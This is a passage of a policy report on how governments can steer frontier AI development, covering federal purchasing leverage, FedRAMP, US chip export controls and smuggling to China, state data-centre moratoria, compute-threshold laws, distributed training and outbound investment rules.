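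A buyer has less power over a supplier whose product it cannot easily match elsewhere, and the government still wanted some of what Anthropic made. In April the company gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, was among the agencies that began using it.

### How much revenue is exposed?

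A rough measure of the government's direct leverage is:

exposure = revenue from federal contracts ÷ total revenue

The companies do not publish their total federal AI sales, but in 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. We can generously assume that each company collected the full amount in a single year.

| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
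|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $14 billion (rate in February 2026) | 1.4% |
| Anthropic | $30 billion (rate in April 2026) | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion (rate at the end of 2025) | 1.0% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $403 billion (2025) | 0.05% |

These revenues have probably grown since, which would make the shares smaller. Civilian agencies add little, because OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year's access for $1 per agency in 2025. But the table leaves out any classified work and sales through contractors such as Palantir. The Clearinghouse says Anthropic warned of cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If Anthropic earned $500 million a year from the government and its contractors, its exposure in February would have been 3.6%.

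A ban puts far more of a developer's revenue at risk if it also covers contractors' private business. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion out of $30 billion, the loss would be 10% of revenue, about 15 times the value of the direct contract.

Hegseth's ban could have done Anthropic more harm by cutting off its computing power than by reducing its sales. Anthropic trains its models on computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors. Read literally, the ban would have stopped them from supplying Anthropic, turning a purchasing rule into a control on an input to training. Both companies kept working with Anthropic, and they and Microsoft soon said they would continue to offer Claude to customers outside the Pentagon.

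xAI is in a different position because it merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Elon Musk, who runs both, expected NASA alone to supply about $1.1 billion of SpaceX's $15.5 billion revenue in 2025, or 7%, and the military is also a large customer. A threat to exclude the whole company would put far more at stake than xAI's own AI contract.

### The cloud security standard

Federal purchasing has had a steadier effect on cloud computing, the renting of computers and software over the internet. Each agency used to run its own security review, so a company might go through much the same review many times. In 2011 the government created a shared certification called FedRAMP. It lists the security controls a service needs, with more required where a breach would do more harm. An independent assessor checks the service against the list, and other agencies can reuse the result.

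The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 926 agency authorisations under the programme in July 2019, up from 390 two years earlier. Fifteen of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme, although OMB required them to. Buyers as well as sellers can therefore bypass a purchasing standard.

Amazon and Microsoft responded by building separate data centres for government customers, though Amazon also had its ordinary American ones certified. Google mainly brought its ordinary cloud up to the standard, so its commercial customers got many of the same protections. Several states have adopted a certification modelled on FedRAMP, which gives companies another reason to meet the standard.

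AI developers have accepted FedRAMP too. Claude received FedRAMP's highest level of approval in June 2025, eight months before the government tried to expel it. But FedRAMP certifies the security of the system a model runs on, and has little to do with how the developer trained the model.

The government could create a similar certificate for safety testing. A developer might have its general model certified if banks and hospitals wanted the same assurance, because the certificate would help it sell to them too. A limit on model capability would not work this way, since most customers want the more capable product. The developer could sell the government a weaker version or give up its government sales, which are about 1% of its revenue.

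## Have chip export controls held back Chinese AI or moved its training elsewhere?

A frontier developer can turn down a research grant or give up its government customers, but it cannot train a model without chips. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China by requiring a licence. Chinese companies now have far less computing power than American ones. But some have obtained smuggled chips, rented computers in other countries or learned to train with less, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

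### How an AI chip is made

A handful of companies dominate each step:

1. **Design.** Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the chips that AI companies buy. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.
2. **Chipmaking machines.** Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind. American and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment.
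3. **Logic.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the part of the chip that does the calculations for nearly all the leading designers.
4. **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic fast enough to keep it busy.
5. **Packaging.** A factory, almost always in Taiwan, joins the logic and memory into one device.
6. **Servers.** Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the devices into servers for data centres.

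Because so few companies can do this work, the US government can restrict chips that never enter the United States. Its rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. Finding a richer backer helped stem cell laboratories but does not help Chinese developers. Alibaba, for example, has plenty of money and still cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips.

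### The rules since 2022

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips and kept selling them. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, so the slowed chips also needed a licence, and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

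Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Trump administration required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The administration let sales resume in July, but IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives.

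President Biden's more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 on paper. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new policy could permit exports of up to a million chips. The government collected a 25% tariff by routing the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States on their way to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

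Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing again withheld permission for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips under the policy in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

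The newest rule took effect two days later. The Commerce Department set out its terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026):

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that they know will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
- They need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies' own sites there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
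- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a Chinese designer's order falls outside the controls.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

As of early December 2026, US companies can still apply for licences to sell chips up to the level of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, though Nvidia has no plans to ship more and Beijing is limiting imports. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. In July, US lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One would make the Blackwell restrictions harder to reverse by writing them into law for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

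### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China. Senators from both parties questioned him about how much he had known (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

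Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) argues that the most important purpose of the hearings was to establish how many chips had been diverted.

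Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the estimate measures other chips by their calculating speed relative to it, so a newer chip counts as several. If the middle estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power in China.

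Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists described, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers sold restricted chips in China and how many chips each one sold. The two results were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. But two cases make up most of the allegations, the one involving Megaspeed and another in which prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It is also unclear from the evidence whether investigators catch 10% of smuggling or 80%.

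Trade records provide independent evidence consistent with chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap of about $3 billion is large.

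CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. By Epoch's estimates, the amount of computing power smuggled tripled from 2024 to 2025, mostly because smugglers switched to faster chips.

### Renting computers abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model without having the chips in China by renting a data centre in Malaysia, sending its data there and bringing home the finished model. Because of this leakage, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips inside the country and those that Chinese companies can rent. American rules generally permitted such rentals until November 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported a year earlier that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia.

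It is hard to say how much training moved elsewhere. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. That is many times what Chinese companies had at home, but most of it went to other customers.

The new rule applies once a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit works out at roughly 760 H100s. Even if each chip managed 10^15 useful calculations a second, which is generous for an H100, that many would take about four years to complete a frontier training run of 10^26 calculations:

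10^26 ÷ (760 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds

Small customers can therefore continue as before, while a company training a frontier model abroad needs a licensed supplier. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which matters to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule's effect will depend on whether data centre owners can tell who their customers are. A company's registration may not show this, as with Megaspeed, which was a Singapore company on paper.

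### Stockpiles and Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before the rules took effect. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions on Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral. A stockpile lasts for some years but loses value as newer chips come out.

Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained stockpiled logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei to use up these stocks in 2026, so its early output overstates what China can make alone.

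| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip (H100s) | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei will produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. The controls cause much of the gap in chip quality. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic chips, cannot buy the best lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

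Memory is the tighter limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia should be getting nine times as much computing power out of each unit of memory. Huawei would therefore make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia (1/99, since 11 × 9 = 99) if it relied on Chinese memory.

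Huawei partly compensates for the restrictions by linking more chips together. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said there is "no need to worry" about them because clusters of Huawei's chips can match foreign ones. This works for a given data centre, but it takes more chips and electricity, and it doesn't increase the supply of memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

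Chinese chips are also harder to train on. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using them delayed the next model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's chips tended to have many defects and were spread across many developers.

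### Training with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, such as better model designs or cleaner data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, released in December 2024, matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on many tests. DeepSeek trained it in under 3 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's model, and used chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rule.

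Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months, according to the online summary *Compute & Hardware*. As a formula:

compute needed after *t* months = compute needed today × (1/2)^(*t* ÷ 8)

Suppose an American company trains a model today with 10^26 calculations. A model of the same ability needs half as many after eight months and an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, after two years. A Chinese company that has only an eighth of the compute can therefore match today's American model in two years.

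The American company can use the better methods too. In two years its 10^26 calculations will train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 today, so the Chinese company will still be two years behind. If both sides have the same methods, the delay depends only on how much more compute one of them has:

delay = 8 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind, but they can't keep it below any fixed level of ability for long. If a government is worried about a specific danger, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon, the controls only delay that danger.

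### How far behind China is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, by Epoch's count. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips, but they are slower on average. These figures are based on where the chips are located, so a computer that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian.

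The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in compute. On Epoch's index of model abilities, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the beginning of 2026. Under the formula above, a seven-month delay would mean that American developers had only about 1.8 times as much compute as Chinese developers, but the two countries' shares of compute differ by a factor of seven.

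Several things could explain the mismatch. The formula assumes equal methods, and Chinese developers may have found better ones or learned from published American work. They can also train on the outputs of American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused some of doing so on a large scale. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers rather than train models. An index of released models also leaves out any better ones that companies haven't released.

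Chinese developers often name compute as their main problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In late 2025, DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 said that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote far more to research. These developers have some interest in saying so, since a shortage makes their results look more impressive, but their companies' orders for Nvidia chips also suggest that they need more compute.

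### Did the controls buy time?

The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI, though no one can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and Chinese factories, plus 660,000 from smuggling. The table uses three guesses for how many China would have had without the controls. The leakage rate is the smuggled amount divided by the loss of legal supply, and the formula gives the delay from China's totals with and without the controls.

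| China's total without controls (a guess) | Loss of legal supply | Leakage rate from smuggling | Delay to Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.3 million | 0.51 | 3 months |
| 4 million | 2.8 million | 0.24 | 9 months |
| 8 million | 6.8 million | 0.10 | 17 months |

The highest guess would mean that China had more than a third of the world's AI computing power, which seems unlikely. Counting computing power rented abroad would raise every leakage rate and shorten every delay. Counting the Chinese chips that companies bought only because they couldn't get American ones would also raise the leakage rates but not change the delays, because China's total already includes those chips. On the other hand, smuggled chips spread among many small buyers are worth less for training than the same number of chips in a single large cluster.

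Critics can fairly object that China would have lagged anyway. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to spend on chips. Beijing's own policy has also kept out American chips, including the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which had nearly as much computing power as Epoch's middle estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Still, the controls must make some difference to Chinese buyers, since they pay smugglers prices that are often well above normal.

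### Did they speed up Chinese chip making?

The main argument against the controls is that they gave Huawei a market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding China "is a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers have to write their software for Huawei's chips, they may never switch back to Nvidia's, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China, but that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

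Huawei's output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after tighter controls on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's sales.

IFP replies that Huawei is held back by how many chips it can make, not by a lack of customers. It can't meet the demand it already has, because American and allied controls keep the necessary machines out of China. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Chinese companies whatever Washington does, as it did by blocking the H20. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argues for keeping the controls, because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia.

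China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, especially for memory, where Chinese output is rising quickly. For this decade the replies seem stronger, because China cannot quickly replace ASML's machines, even with more money and determination. Epoch thinks Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines are unlikely to pay off before 2030. If they succeed after that, the United States will lose its most effective control, and the controls will have helped motivate China's effort.

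### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. They would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through a website or an app. Technology already public would be exempt, and companies releasing open models would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

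The draft could affect Chinese training abroad, because a company that rents a foreign data centre has to put its model and training software there, which might count as an export. A Chinese developer could then need Beijing's permission to send the model out, while the data centre's operator needed Washington's permission to supply the chips. Together, these requirements might stop Chinese developers from renting data centres abroad and push them back towards Huawei's chips.

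### Where the withheld chips go

The export controls probably haven't reduced the total amount of frontier AI, and they were never meant to. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so when Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can usually sell it elsewhere. IFP thought the January policy might allow China to buy a million H200s, which would have given it more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Those chips amount to about 4% of Nvidia's production for the year, and American companies would gladly have bought them.

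A government that wanted to slow frontier AI everywhere would have to limit how many chips all developers could get, including those in its own country. Such a limit would be easier to enforce than most rules because TSMC makes the logic for nearly all of the best chips and ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC uses. But the United States has used its influence over this supply chain to decide who gets the chips, and American developers have received most of them.

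## Would limits on data centres or investment hold, or send AI development abroad?

Chip export controls restrict foreign developers, but US companies do most of the world's frontier training. To slow those companies, a government would have to limit what they build, what they train or how they raise money. American states and towns have begun to limit data centres, mainly because residents worry about electricity bills and water. Local opposition has delayed or ended many projects, but there seems to be no documented case of one moving abroad as a result.

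### State and local moratoria

New York was the first state to act. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state's environmental regulator from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Projects can continue if their applications were already complete or if they need only local permits. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year. State legislators have passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit, which was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

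A 50-megawatt site is large enough to train a frontier model. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site can run 25,000 of them. At 10^15 useful calculations a second per chip, a training run of 10^26 calculations would take about 46 days:

10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 10^15) = 4 × 10^6 seconds

Developers want much bigger sites because they also run experiments and serve customers. New York's limit would hinder that expansion without preventing a frontier training run.

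Texas matters more to the industry. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states that no project can move forward until the audit is complete. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The grid operator hoped to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), so the order may delay projects by only a few months.

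Other states have done less:

- Oregon has paused requests to use state land for data centres until July 2027, according to Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. The governor also asked the environmental regulator to pause permits. Local officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has many data centres, told Sierra (2026), in *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, that they expected building to continue.
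- Maine's legislature voted to freeze approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one popular project, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.
- New Hampshire's governor plans to propose a moratorium in 2027. The state has almost no data centres, as Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) points out.
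- Virginia legislators proposed moratoria in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026)).

By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications. Memphis, where xAI trains its models, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium (Building Design+Construction 2026, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*).

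Local governments don't always have the legal power to keep limits on data centres in place. Hill County, apparently the first in Texas to pass a data centre moratorium, replaced it with a checklist for developers after a lawsuit (Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

### The federal proposal

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and let communities reject data centres.

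A company could not easily avoid the moratorium by dividing a site into smaller ones, because the bill treats connected sites under common ownership as a single data centre. The bill sets a 20-megawatt threshold, but it also covers smaller sites that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define.

The bill would also address relocation by banning exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to stop a global race in its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Since no country seems to have comparable laws yet, the ban would initially cover most of the world. It would not shut down existing data centres in the US or abroad, so developers could keep training on the chips they have.

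Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and some House Democrats promptly called for the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Others oppose it, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who told Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". The bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, whose administration promotes data centres, would probably veto a new version.

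### Projects that stopped, and where they went

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that the same group counted 48 such projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025.

These totals include both projects that are six months late and projects that will never be built, and they don't show whether the developers found other sites. Developers often look for land and power in several places at once, so losing one application may not set them back much. Some delays also have causes other than opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate that 30–50% of the projects due in 2026 would be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

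Data centre projects that faced local opposition have had different outcomes. In Edgecombe County, North Carolina, a developer dropped a $19.2 billion project after residents objected and officials discussed a two-year moratorium. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) also mentions investors' concerns and does not name a replacement site. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

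In the clearest case of a project moving, a developer told Spanish Fork, Utah, that it would no longer build at its planned site, and it appeared to want another site in the same city (Daily Herald's *Data center applicant tells Spanish Fork it plans to move project location* (2026)). The council had just changed its rules to allow the original plan, so a restriction may not have been the reason.

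A developer blocked in one county can try another, which is much easier than going overseas. A national moratorium would remove that option and make foreign sites more attractive.

### US companies' sites abroad

American developers are already planning very large data centres in other countries, to be near customers, to find power and to attract foreign money. These are some of the plans they announced in 2025:

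| Site | Companies | Announced plan | US licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | OpenAI and Oracle, with the Emirati company G42 | 1 gigawatt, within a 5-gigawatt campus | Required |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI, with the state-backed company Humain | 500 megawatts | Required |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google, with Indian partners | $15 billion over five years, at gigawatt scale | Generally not required |
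| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft, with Nscale and Start Campus | $10 billion | Generally not required |

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At 10^15 useful calculations a second per chip, either company could use its full allotment to complete a 10^26 training run in about 33 days. The US government has therefore approved enough chips for frontier training in the Gulf, but it can still refuse the much larger numbers that a gigawatt site needs.

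Microsoft, Google and Oracle have announced investments in Malaysia, where they can use the November 2026 chip rule's exemption for American companies' own sites. The US government would need a new rule to withhold chips from sites in most of Europe.

An American developer needs no special licence to send a trained model to its own site in a friendly country. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most capable closed models' weights.

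Moving abroad has its own risks. Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. A company that depends on a foreign government for power and land must also accept that government's terms.

### Limits based on training compute

A law can also apply to a model according to how many calculations its developer used to train it. For a standard language model, a good approximation is:

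training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable settings, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 calculations for the training run. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward the total. Developers can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the length of the run.

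The main laws that use such thresholds create duties and do not cap training:

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 calculations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents.
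- New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

The European law applies to any model that a company puts on the EU market, even if it was trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi. To avoid the law, the developer would have to keep the model out of Europe, or train and use it only internally. California's definition also applies regardless of where the chips are, because it depends on how much compute the developer used.

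Dividing a training run between ten sites doesn't keep a developer under the threshold either, because these laws count the total compute. A developer would have a better chance if it stopped just short of the threshold and used more efficient methods, or improved a model that somebody else trained. California counts later fine-tuning, and the European Commission's guidance counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data, which closes some of these gaps. But regulators depend heavily on the developer's own figures.

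### Can developers spread a training run across sites?

Splitting up a training run is much more useful for getting around limits on the size of a data centre. Twenty sites of just under 50 megawatts would together provide about a gigawatt. The difficulty is communication between sites, because in ordinary training all the chips exchange results after every step, and each step takes seconds.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, each site must send 16 trillion bits every time they combine, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second. Sending that much after every ten-second step would be impractical, but sending it every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, would add only about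 3% to the training time.

Combining results less often could make the model worse, but Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* that the method held up well as models grew, in tests of models with up to 10 billion parameters. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported using a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over fairly ordinary network links. Frontier models are far larger, so these results do not prove that the method works for them.

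The biggest companies can also buy much faster connections. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre so both sites can work on the same model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

Training over the ordinary internet, with many small groups of chips, is well behind. One of the largest attempts, Covenant-72B (2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations by the formula above, roughly 1/200 of a 10^26 run.

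A well-funded developer could probably get around a 50-megawatt limit by dividing a training run among smaller sites, at some cost, but it would still need land, power and fibre at each one. Hiding a frontier training run from a government that was looking for it would be much harder. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty under which countries would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A threshold that low would catch nearly all the pieces of a divided run, but inspectors would also have to monitor many ordinary laboratories and businesses.

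### The US outbound investment rule

The closest thing in AI to a restriction on private research money is a Treasury Department rule, in force since 2 January 2025, on American investment in Chinese companies. It covers AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. For AI, the treatment depends on what the Chinese company is developing:

| AI system | American investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Prohibited |
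| Trained with more than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited at any size |
| Other systems trained with more than 10^23 | Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury |

The rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under US law and to anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also keep the foreign companies it controls from making prohibited investments. Investing through a Cayman Islands holding company does not by itself avoid the rule, which also covers investments in companies outside China whose Chinese subsidiaries account for most of their revenue, profit or spending. But the rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares.

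In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to more technologies and countries, including Russia and Iran. It gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, and the original rule applies until the new ones take effect.

The prohibition starts at a high level of training computation. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. If that had been its largest model, an American buying a stake in DeepSeek after January 2025 would only have had to notify the Treasury.

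It is hard to tell how much money the rule has kept out of China. US venture investment there had already fallen from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, before President Biden announced the policy in August 2023. China's slowing economy and its crackdown on its technology companies had put investors off, though some may also have expected restrictions. Sequoia, a leading American venture firm, announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, which continued to back Chinese AI companies under the name HongShan.

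The leading Chinese developers found other funding. A hedge fund run by its founder paid for DeepSeek's early models, Alibaba invested heavily in Moonshot, and a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company backed Zhipu. In January 2026 Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, each raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. Once those shares were trading, Americans could generally buy them.

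Smaller companies may have had more trouble, as ordinary universities did after 2001. American investors also provide advice and contacts that a state fund may lack. But nobody appears to have identified a leading Chinese developer that stopped training because it lacked American capital, and access to chips has limited Chinese developers more.

### Manus

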